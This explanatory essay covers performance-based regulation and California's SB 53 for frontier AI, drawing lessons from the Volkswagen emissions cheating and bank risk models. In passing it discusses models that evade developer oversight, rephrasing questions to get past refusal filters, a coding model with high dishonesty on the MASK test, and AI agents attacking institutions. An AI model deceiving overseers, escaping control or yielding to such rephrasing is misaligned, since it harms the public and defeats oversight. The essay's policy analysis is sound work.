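Unlike New Zealand's code, American emissions law had a numerical limit and a standard test, but Volkswagen evaded it for nearly seven years. Coglianese and Nash recount in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the company's engines met the limit when connected to laboratory monitors, then switched to another mode on the road and emitted more than 40 times the legal limit. The scandal led to a $14.7 billion judgment against Volkswagen.

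Makers of heavy truck engines had done much the same in the 1990s. Coglianese and Nash report that those engines released more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers settled for $83 million after the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sued them in 1998. The campaign group PEER says the settlement required them to show compliance through tests of vehicles in use. The EPA published a wider rule on in-use testing in 2005, but it covered heavy-duty diesel engines and not Volkswagen's cars.

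The regulator could easily set the required result and the limit, but it could not judge from a laboratory result alone how the car would behave afterwards. Correcting that took very little builder expertise. *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, published in The Regulatory Review, reports that a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two Volkswagens on the road. Those tests were enough to start the discovery, and neither the group nor the researcher had to know how to design a diesel engine.

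The lesson for AI is to compare test results with behaviour in real use. Outsiders can buy access to a released model and test it, much as the researcher tested the cars, but they cannot see what other customers do with it because the developer has those records. Rare failures are also much harder to catch. The Volkswagens polluted so heavily that tests on two of them revealed the problem, but someone looking for a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses could run thousands of tests without finding it.

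### Banks' internal risk models

Bank regulators let companies calculate the measure themselves. Under the international rules known as Basel II, a bank had to hold capital, money that can absorb losses, in proportion to the risk of its loans. With its supervisor's approval, a bank could use its own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A formula then converted those estimates into a capital requirement meant to cover the bank's losses in 999 years out of 1,000.

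Supervisors had to judge the models because nobody can check such a target by waiting to see whether banks fail. By the rule of three, that check would take about 3,000 independent years of banking without a failure, and the years are not independent because a recession hits many banks at once.

Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the results in Germany in their 2016 working paper *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. German banks moved their loans to the new system at different times, which let the economists compare loans under the old and new rules. Actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks had estimated for regulatory purposes. For a loan with a stated default risk of 1 per cent, an error of that size would make the true risk 1.5 to 2 per cent.

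Loans made under the banks' own models also defaulted more often, even though the banks had reported them as less risky. The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew the risk was higher. They may therefore have understated it deliberately, rather than through the "legitimate self-delusion" that the workshop participant worried about.

In this case the supervisors could not tell whether an estimate was honest until borrowers began to default. They could inspect the models and draw on experience in lending, but the banks still gained from reporting less risk. The comparison with AI is strongest where a developer's own estimate decides which safeguards it needs, since a lower estimate could save money or allow an earlier release. The comparison probably understates the difficulty, because a large bank has enough defaults to reveal a biased model within a few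 years, while an AI regulator would have no comparable record of catastrophes to check a developer's estimate against.

### A model with no single job

Coglianese and Crum doubt outcome-based rules for AI more generally. They accept that such rules could suit a narrow tool, such as a legal research program that checks citations, because a regulator can define a correct answer and count the mistakes. A general-purpose model can do far too many things for that. They argue that the rule will be incomplete unless the regulator can specify every problem in advance. Even where officials foresee a problem, they may have no practical way to test or monitor for it. Coglianese and Crum would rather have companies set their own performance standards under a management-based rule.

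The objection about incompleteness is much stronger against a law that tries to cover every harm than against one limited to catastrophes. A legislature can forbid help with biological weapons without listing every use of a model. It can accept an incomplete rule and leave lesser harms to other laws. The objection about monitoring still applies because catastrophic risk is hard to measure. Letting the company set its own standard does not resolve this, since someone outside the company still has to judge whether the standard is strict enough.

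### Liability as an outcome-based rule

A legislature can also skip the measurements and require a developer to pay for the harm its model causes. Liability is an outcome-based rule that a court applies after the harm has occurred. As Coglianese and Crum point out, the regulator need not know in advance whether harm will come from bad data, the model's design or the way the developer trained it. Writing about risk in general, the economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that when companies know much more about a risk than the state does, that is a reason to make them pay for harm rather than tell them how to prevent it.

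A court then has to make some of the judgments that the legislature avoided, starting with whether the model caused the harm. Suppose someone uses a chatbot to plan an attack, but could have found half the instructions in a library. The court needs to know how much difference the model made, which is close to what a capability evaluation tries to measure. Under a negligence rule, it must also decide whether the developer took reasonable care. Judges have never trained frontier models, so they will rely on expert witnesses, many of whom may have worked for the companies. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it caused however careful it was, so the court doesn't have to judge care but must still decide causation.

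Coglianese and Crum think liability should be part of AI regulation but doubt that it is enough. It applies after the harm has occurred, and uncertainty about how a court will rule may weaken its deterrent effect. The responsible party might be the developer, the supplier of the data, a company that adapted the model, or the user. Because models often solve problems in unexpected ways, victims may struggle to prove that a harm was foreseeable. Very strict rules may also lead companies to hold back useful products.

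A company also cannot pay for a large enough disaster. Shavell counted this among the main reasons to regulate in advance. If a developer with assets of $50 billion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion. Since the company can lose no more than it has, its expected payment is $50 million, and it has little financial reason to care about the other $950 million.

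This happened in New Zealand on a smaller scale. Many of the builders' companies no longer existed when the claims came. Under the rules on shared liability, councils had to cover the missing parties' share as well as their own, so they were often what Layton calls the "last person standing". The national government eventually offered to pay a quarter of approved repair costs, with participating councils paying another quarter. Layton warns that companies that expect a rescue will take more risks. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* also describes how insurance and tort law, the law of compensation for harm, had limited ability to identify and price the main causes of the leaks.

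The law professor Gabriel Weil has probably given the best defense of liability, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposes strict liability for the distinctive dangers of advanced AI, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. He also proposes that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to something much worse. A company would then pay for part of the uninsurable risk before the disaster, while it still had money. Compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to examine the developer's safeguards before release.

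This answers much of the objection that liability comes too late. If the developer in the example also had a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident that exposed the same flaw, an extra $9.5 billion in damages, which it could afford, would restore the missing $950 million of expected cost. But to set that amount, the court would need to know that the disaster had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would have cost $1 trillion. If the chance was really 1 in 10,000, the right award would be about a tenth as large. The jury would have to estimate the risk of something that has never happened, probably from evidence that the developer produced.

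## What SB 53 requires a developer to write, follow and publish

Before California passed SB 53, it considered SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That bill drew criticism for imposing new liability on developers for harm caused by AI, according to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025). It would also have required developers to build in a way to shut down their models, and cloud computing companies to verify their customers' identities. The law firm ZwillGen lists other SB 1047 requirements that SB 53 left out: safety procedures before training, yearly third-party audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, and penalties calculated as a percentage of computing costs.

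The shutdown requirement was the closest of these to a prescriptive rule. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that critics called it technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run copies that the developer cannot switch off. Someone who has never trained a model can see this problem, but they need to know how developers distribute models.

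In his veto statement, Newsom asked for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he convened a working group to recommend it. In his announcement (Governor of California, 2024), Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at UC Berkeley, offered to help. Chayes led the group with Fei-Fei Li and Tino Cuéllar. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group produced, drew on empirical research, historical analysis and simulations, and described its approach as "trust but verify". Government would rely on developers to describe their risks and safeguards, and independent parties would check those descriptions.

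Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, wrote SB 53 to put the report's recommendations into law. A California State Assembly analysis called the bill "very light-touch". LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Assembly passed it 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

### Which developers and which risks

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold. Most of the duties fall only on *large* frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, which an accountant can check.

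Suppose a start-up with revenue of $400 million trains a model above the threshold. It must publish a short report when it releases the model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and make no false statements about catastrophic risk. Unlike a large developer, it does not have to write a safety plan. The civil penalty clause covers only large developers, so the Attorney General could not use it to fine the start-up even if the start-up published nothing.

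The act's definition of catastrophic risk determines which risks a developer must plan for and which assessments it must summarise. Casualties or property damage count only if the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed it; or evades the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack in which a criminal directs the model through each step would probably fall outside the second category, and a developer's plan could then lawfully omit it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

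The definition also excludes information that anyone could find in "substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. Under SB 53, the developer is the first to apply that exclusion, which requires judging how much difference the model made. A court would face the same question in a liability case.

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion in SB 53 define the subject that a developer must write about. An outcome-based rule might forbid a developer to exceed them, but SB 53 does not. It requires no particular outcome and imposes only a management-based rule and a disclosure duty.

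### The ten subjects of a frontier AI framework

The plan is called a frontier AI framework. A large developer must describe in it how it approaches ten subjects:

1. using national and international standards and the industry's best practices;
2. setting thresholds for deciding whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
3. applying safeguards, depending on the results of those assessments;
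4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
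9. governing itself so that staff carry all this out;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including a model that gets round the company's oversight.

Legislators could write this sensible list without having trained a model, largely because developers had already put much of it, and the expertise behind it, in their public frameworks. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers had voluntarily made such frameworks an industry practice, but said that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for SB 53 and for laws in New York and the European Union.

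The wording gives developers wide discretion. The framework must describe "how the large frontier developer approaches" each subject. The second subject covers thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so the developer decides what level of ability in virology, for example, is dangerous enough to meet a threshold. Two companies could test equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions about whether they meet the threshold, and both would comply.

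The fifth subject is the clearest case. The act requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties, but doesn't require it to use any. A company could probably comply by explaining that it prefers its own staff. A later clause supports this reading, since it requires the developer to report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in assessing a model, and that extent can be zero. The fourth subject mentions the adequacy of safeguards, but the developer reviews that itself.

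### How a promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so a developer that ignores its framework breaks California law. Under the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, by contrast, a company could write a plan, keep it from the public and ignore it.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that two outside teams will each spend 20 working days testing every new model before release, then releases a model after one team has spent a week on it. An investigator could establish the violation from contracts and calendars, with no knowledge of AI. If the company had promised only to "engage external experts where appropriate", the same release would be very hard to challenge, because somebody would first have to show that more testing was appropriate, and the company wrote the framework so that it decides what is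 appropriate.

A precise promise gives the state more to enforce than a vague one, so a cautious company has some reason to promise less than it actually does. The act sets no minimum level of detail, but it tells courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which may discourage the vaguest drafting.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest the penalty applies to, takes in about $1.4 million a day. If it expects to gain more than a day's revenue by releasing a model before finishing the promised tests, the fine alone will not deter it. The act does not specify how to count violations, so a court might find several in one release. Bad publicity could also cost the company much more than the fine.

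The act also gives the state a source of information inside the company. A developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These employees have the knowledge that officials lack. But if an employee reports that a safeguard is too weak, and the company has applied it just as the company promised in its framework, SB 53 provides no penalty for the danger.

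### What the public sees and what the state sees

When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report. The basic version contains seven items, none of them about catastrophic risk: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the involvement of third-party evaluators, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. It may put all this in the system card, the document about a model's abilities and limits that many developers already publish at release.

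A developer summarises the assessments "conducted pursuant to" its framework, so how much it has to summarise depends on how thorough the planned assessments are.

A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others. For models used internally, a large developer must send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from that use to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster-response agency. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses "another reasonable schedule" and tells the agency in writing. The act gives Cal OES no express power to reject that schedule. If a developer chose six months and an official thought that too long, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that it was unreasonable. The argument would depend on how quickly the risk from an unreleased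 model can change.

These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and Cal OES must restrict them to staff who need to know their contents. The agency must review reports of critical safety incidents, but the act does not require it to review the summaries and contains no procedure for demanding the full assessment behind one.

Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Some redaction is necessary, since a detailed account of how a model helped to design a pathogen could help somebody make one. The developer decides what to remove, but must describe and justify the redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. If a company redacts its test results for reasons of public safety, readers can't judge whether the results were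 dangerous or merely embarrassing, though an investigator who later obtains the full text could.

### False statements made in good faith

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not apply to good-faith statements that were "reasonable under the circumstances".

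To qualify for that exception, a developer must have made the statement in good faith and had a reasonable basis for it. Suppose a company asks its model ten questions, receives ten refusals, and announces in good faith that the model cannot help an amateur make a nerve agent. A chemist then gets full instructions from the model by rephrasing a question. A court would still have to decide whether ten questions were a reasonable basis for the claim, and the judge would need to hear expert witnesses on what a competent evaluator does.

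This is the closest SB 53 comes to letting an outsider judge the quality of a developer's assessment, and it could catch some of the sincere self-deception that worried participants in the workshop on performance standards. But if the company had written only that it asked the model ten questions, without drawing any further conclusion, the statement would have been true and the weak test would have broken no rule.

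### Who makes each decision

| Decision | Who makes it under SB 53 | What the act provides |
|---|---|---|
| How large a harm is catastrophic | Legislature | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Which abilities make a model potentially catastrophic | Developer | It defines and assesses its own thresholds |
| Which tests to run | Developer | No named test and no minimum |
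| Which safeguards to apply | Developer | It describes how it applies them |
| Whether the safeguards are adequate for release | Developer | It describes how it reviews them |
| Whether to use third parties | Developer | It describes its approach and reports how far they were involved |
| How often to report on internal use | Developer, within reason | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
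| What to redact | Developer, on listed grounds | It gives a justification and keeps the original for five years |
| When to change the framework | Developer | It reviews the framework at least once a year |
| Whether the developer followed its framework | Court, if the Attorney General sues | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Whether a false statement was reasonable | Court, if the Attorney General sues | Good faith alone is not a defence |
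| Which developers and models the law covers | Legislature | Yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology |

The technical job in the last row belongs to California's Department of Technology. By January 2027, and every year after that, it must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to consider, among other things, whether a company could tell before training that the law would cover it, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. An earlier draft let the Attorney General make rules, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the final version replaced this with recommendations to the Legislature. The department's review does not have to cover the definition of catastrophic risk or the ten subjects.

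The act also sets out plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, with expert staff to run it and support its users. The cluster could eventually give academics some of the experience now concentrated in companies. But the provision takes effect only if the Legislature funds it, and the first result would be a report on how to build the cluster.

### Changing the plan

A large developer may change its framework at any time. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act sets no standard for the justification and gives no official the power to reject it.

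Anthropic's best-known safety document, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), shows how such a change works. The first version, published in September 2023, defined levels of ability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI, that version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten version 3.0, saying it wanted to keep what had worked, improve the rest, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", regular risk reports and provisions for external review. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He noted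 that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

If the RSP had been Anthropic's framework under SB 53, the company would have had until 26 March to publish the new text and a justification. It published both on the day of the change, so it would have complied. California could not have held the company to the old version or required it to show that the new one was as safe.

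Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its RSP, to comply with SB 53, and introduced it in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). Anthropic says the framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control, and that much of it grew out of practices the company had followed for years. It calls the RSP voluntary. A developer with two documents can therefore try to keep its more ambitious promises in the one it believes the law doesn't cover.

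That may not work completely. SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, so the Attorney General might argue that a voluntary policy also counts as one. SB 53 also bans misleading statements about the management of catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them.

The act also does not settle which version of a framework binds a developer during the 30 days it has to publish a change. Suppose a developer loosens its framework on 1 March, releases a model under the looser terms on 2 March, and publishes the new framework on 31 March. For most of the month, the public would be reading promises that no longer applied, but the developer could argue that it had always complied with the framework then in force. If it claimed in its transparency report to have fulfilled the framework while the old version was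 still on its website, it might have misled the public. A simple amendment requiring publication before a change takes effect would remove the doubt.

Letting a company revise its plan quickly helps it correct mistakes. The changelog published with version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP lists four revisions between February and July 2026, and a company that needed official approval for each correction might leave known mistakes in place. But the same freedom lets a company drop a safeguard that has become expensive. To distinguish the two, someone has to judge whether the new safeguards are adequate, and SB 53 does not assign that task to anyone outside the company.

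### Could a developer promise almost nothing?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but argues that it would be a poor model for a federal law. The group writes that nothing in the law prevents a large company from publishing a framework that amounts to "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". A company that does promise something can withdraw the promise by publishing an update. The law also doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it finds in a model already in use.

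ARI probably overstates the first point slightly. A one-line refusal to do anything would hardly count as "technical and organizational protocols", so a court could find that the company had not published a framework. A company could avoid that finding by publishing a few pages that describe brief tests and a meeting to discuss the results. ARI is right that nothing in the act ensures those tests are good enough.

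Under SB 53, a developer's duty to mitigate a known risk depends on what it has promised to do. Two developers might each discover that their model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. One has promised not to release such a model until its filters block 99 per cent of test requests, and the other has promised to "consider appropriate mitigations". The first would break the law if it released the model before its filters met that standard. The second could consider mitigations, decide that none was appropriate, and release the model. It would have to summarise its findings truthfully. If it discovered a critical safety incident that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, but SB 53 would not require it to withdraw the model.

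SB 53 leaves a developer's existing legal duties in place, and a published assessment showing that a company knew of a danger could be powerful evidence in a negligence case. When the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026, the caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the older statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. These other laws narrow the gap that ARI identifies, but mostly after somebody has been harmed.

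Anthropic endorsed the bill for reasons that partly answer the criticism. It wrote that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed, and would hold companies to their commitments under threat of a fine. On this account, the law only has to stop companies from quietly abandoning good practices when competition gets harder. Anthropic also valued the flexibility the law gives developers in how they implement safety measures. A company naturally likes a law that matches what it already does, so Anthropic's support is weak evidence that the law is strict enough. The reasoning is still sound for a company that has made serious promises, but there is little to enforce against one that has not.

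In August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed amending SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The amendments would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could lead to break-ins on other people's systems, and to strengthen security against models that get round internal controls. These specific duties would apply whatever a developer's own framework promised.

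The Carnegie Endowment's reply, in a November 2026 report by Ziosi, Singer and their co-writers, is that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later rules. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by having companies disclose what they find so that policymakers can learn from it. If that is the aim, a weak framework published honestly is still useful, because legislators can use it to decide where to set a minimum. John Bailey makes a similar case in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calling mandated transparency "the right starting point" for technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

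Some of the people behind this argument have ties to the companies and agencies it concerns. Cuéllar, who helped lead the California Report and then helped write the Carnegie report, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Michael Chen, who also helped write the Carnegie report, has moved to Cal OES, which suggests one way for the agency to acquire expertise.

The argument from evidence works only if the disclosures are good enough to learn from and the later rules arrive before the harm they are supposed to prevent. The quality of the disclosures is uncertain when each company picks its own thresholds, summarises its own results and makes its own redactions. The Legislature's findings call for "standardized, and objective reporting", but the act prescribes no common test or format for comparing companies' results. The California Report itself, in a passage that ARI quotes, warned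 that "transparency alone is insufficient" and cited the tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding despite the evidence available.

California began considering further AI rules within a year of SB 53 taking effect. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for mandatory safety standards and oversight. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they include state standards for safety and security, and the power to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Adopting them would restore part of what Newsom vetoed in 2024. The recommendations fit the idea of SB 53 as a first step. But Newsom convened the panel after AI agents had attacked governments, banks and private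 companies, so the attacks may have done more to prompt the recommendations than anything developers disclosed under the law.

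## What outsiders learn from the published frameworks

A law that makes companies publish their safety plans opens those plans to people who know more than the state's officials. A researcher might compare one developer's frontier AI framework with a rival's and notice what is missing. A journalist then reports the gap, a customer or investor asks the company about it, and the company improves its framework to end the embarrassment. The regulator needs no experts of its own, because one good reader can inform millions of people who never open the document.

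For that to happen:

1. The company has to write something specific enough that a reader could catch it breaking its word.
2. Somebody who can judge the content has to spend time reading it.
3. Companies have to cover the same subjects in similar terms, so that the reader can compare them.
4. The reader's verdict has to reach people the company depends on, in a form they can use.
5. Those people have to care enough to buy elsewhere, sell their shares, turn down a job or change the law.

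Judging the content is the only one of these tasks that takes much knowledge of AI. Several groups have tried it since 2025.

### Scoring the promises

The most detailed reading comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0 per cent on a criterion if its framework never mentions the subject, and up to 100 per cent for a full and firm commitment, so "we will" earns more than "we may consider". Two researchers did the scoring and two others checked it for consistency. The team published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so readers can see where they disagree.

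Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, OpenAI scored 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18. These low scores don't mean much alone, because the criteria describe what industries with decades of practice would do. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 per cent, which is a more useful figure. Since some company has already made each of those commitments, a legislature could use them as a list of plausible minimum requirements. Some may be hard to keep, though. On 16 of the criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five leading developers, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may face less pressure to carry out their commitments.

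Much of this reading required no experience training models. Anyone familiar with corporate risk management can see that eight of the twelve frameworks mention no executive risk officer and seven don't mention internal audit. Nine scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. But the scores measure whether a company has made a commitment, not how good the commitment is. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well by defining a threshold and then setting it too high to catch a dangerous model. They also had to score the documents as written, without confirming that companies followed them. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised to share evaluation results.

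The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, used readers with more technical knowledge for its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The panel included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and David Krueger, a founding research director of the UK AI Security Institute. They found that some of the leading developers' frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and a clear account of who makes the final decision.

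| Company | Stelling and colleagues, framework score | Future of Life Institute, framework grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two rankings differ only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind, even though some companies changed their frameworks between assessments. An investor could probably trust the broad order. The grades are harder to interpret, because the panellists chose their own weights and FLI keeps their individual grades confidential. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a D- for their frameworks without having published one, largely in recognition of Chinese regulation. The overall grades also depend partly on agreement with campaigners, since one indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence.

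METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, is probably better placed than most outsiders to judge whether a threshold is sensible. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the companies' documents without scoring them. It lists what they share, such as a timetable for evaluations and a procedure for updating the policy, and notes where they differ. METR's index page, *Published company policies*, says that listing a document is not an endorsement and that METR hopes to encourage "dialogue, comparison, and critique".

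That page also shows how quickly an assessment of a framework goes out of date. It lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2, and Anthropic replaced it before they finished their paper.

Careful readers can at least catch a company weakening its promises. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had defined a threshold for automated AI research partly as doubling the rate of progress from 2020 to 2024. In the next version of its framework, the company wrote only of "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates. It also added a provision that lets it consider how little risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. Spotting such changes takes patience more than expertise, but it is harder to judge whether a change was a sensible correction. Stelling and colleagues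 say that outsiders often cannot tell without an explanation from the company.

### The Transparency Index

A company's framework describes what it intends to do. Outsiders need facts about its models to learn what it did, and companies disclosed fewer of these facts in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about the data and computation behind their main model, its properties, and how people use it. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

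The fall somewhat overstates the change, because the researchers had replaced many of their indicators, added new companies, and gathered the information themselves for six companies that filed no report. Some of the fall was real, however. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation and energy it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it didn't.

The index also offers some evidence on whether bad publicity changes how companies behave. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies try to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. If so, public comparison may end the worst practices without leading companies to do much better than average.

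Companies tend to publish the results of their safety tests, but often with too little detail about the method for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. This matters because, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed, a model trained on the test problems can get a score that overstates its ability.

### One clause in xAI's framework

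xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, states that it complies with SB 53. For biological and chemical weapons it sets one numerical condition for releasing a model. xAI and the biosecurity group SecureBio wrote a set of harmless and restricted questions, and the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones.

An outsider can check whether the limit exists, whether xAI has loosened it since the last version, and whether any figure xAI publishes falls below it. A virologist with access to Grok can also write her own restricted questions and count how many it answers. If Grok answered half of them, she would have good reason for alarm, but xAI could reply that its own questions are different.

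Only xAI can check the rate itself, because it holds the questions and the model's responses. It has good reason to keep the questions secret, since a public list would show attackers what to ask. But secrecy also means xAI could lower the rate without making the model any safer, by swapping subtle questions for blunt ones that the model refuses more easily.

Part of the clause is too vague for even xAI's staff to apply without filling in missing details. It leaves out how many questions there are, whether a partial answer counts, and whether the testers ask each question once or keep rephrasing it to get past the filters. A model that always answers the same 4 questions out of 100 and refuses the rest would pass, and so would one that answers any question 4 per cent of the time. Someone who put the same question to the second model 50 times would have about an 87 per cent chance of getting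 at least one answer (1 − 0.96^50 ≈ 0.87), assuming each attempt is independent. The number of questions also matters because, if a model answers 4 out of 100, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate across similar questions is about 9 per cent, nearly twice the limit.

The clause also doesn't show that 1 in 20 is safe. One answer about the hardest step in making a pathogen could matter more than ten answers from a textbook. A virologist who has never trained a model may well judge that risk better than an AI engineer. xAI itself worked with experts from SecureBio, the research organisation RAND and other bodies to identify the steps at which its models should refuse to help.

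For loss of control, xAI chose a public test instead. The test, MASK, compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie, and anyone with access to the model can run it. xAI requires a dishonesty rate below 50 per cent, a limit it had already adopted voluntarily in August 2025. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week later xAI released a coding model with a score of 71.9 per cent, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a model built for coding. Gallagher argues that losing control of a coding agent may be the greater danger.

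Because the test is public, the figure is easy to establish, so people argued instead about which models the limit covers. The December framework still doesn't specify whether a coding model is exempt. A reader without technical training can also doubt that a model should qualify for release if it lies 49 per cent of the time, even under pressure.

### What changed around January 2026

The legislature knew that the major developers already published frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report on legislation up to June 2026, finds that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. This suggests that SB 53 changed the frameworks' legal status more than their content, and the evidence mostly supports this.

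Companies responded to the deadline. Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). xAI followed eleven days later. FLI reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. California's law was only part of the reason, because the EU's code of practice asks its signatories for similar documents.

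The law does not seem to have led any major developer to publish its first framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, that had promised to publish one under an international agreement but had not. In July 2026, FLI found that Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no framework, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba had none either. It is unclear whether SB 53 covers any of these four companies.

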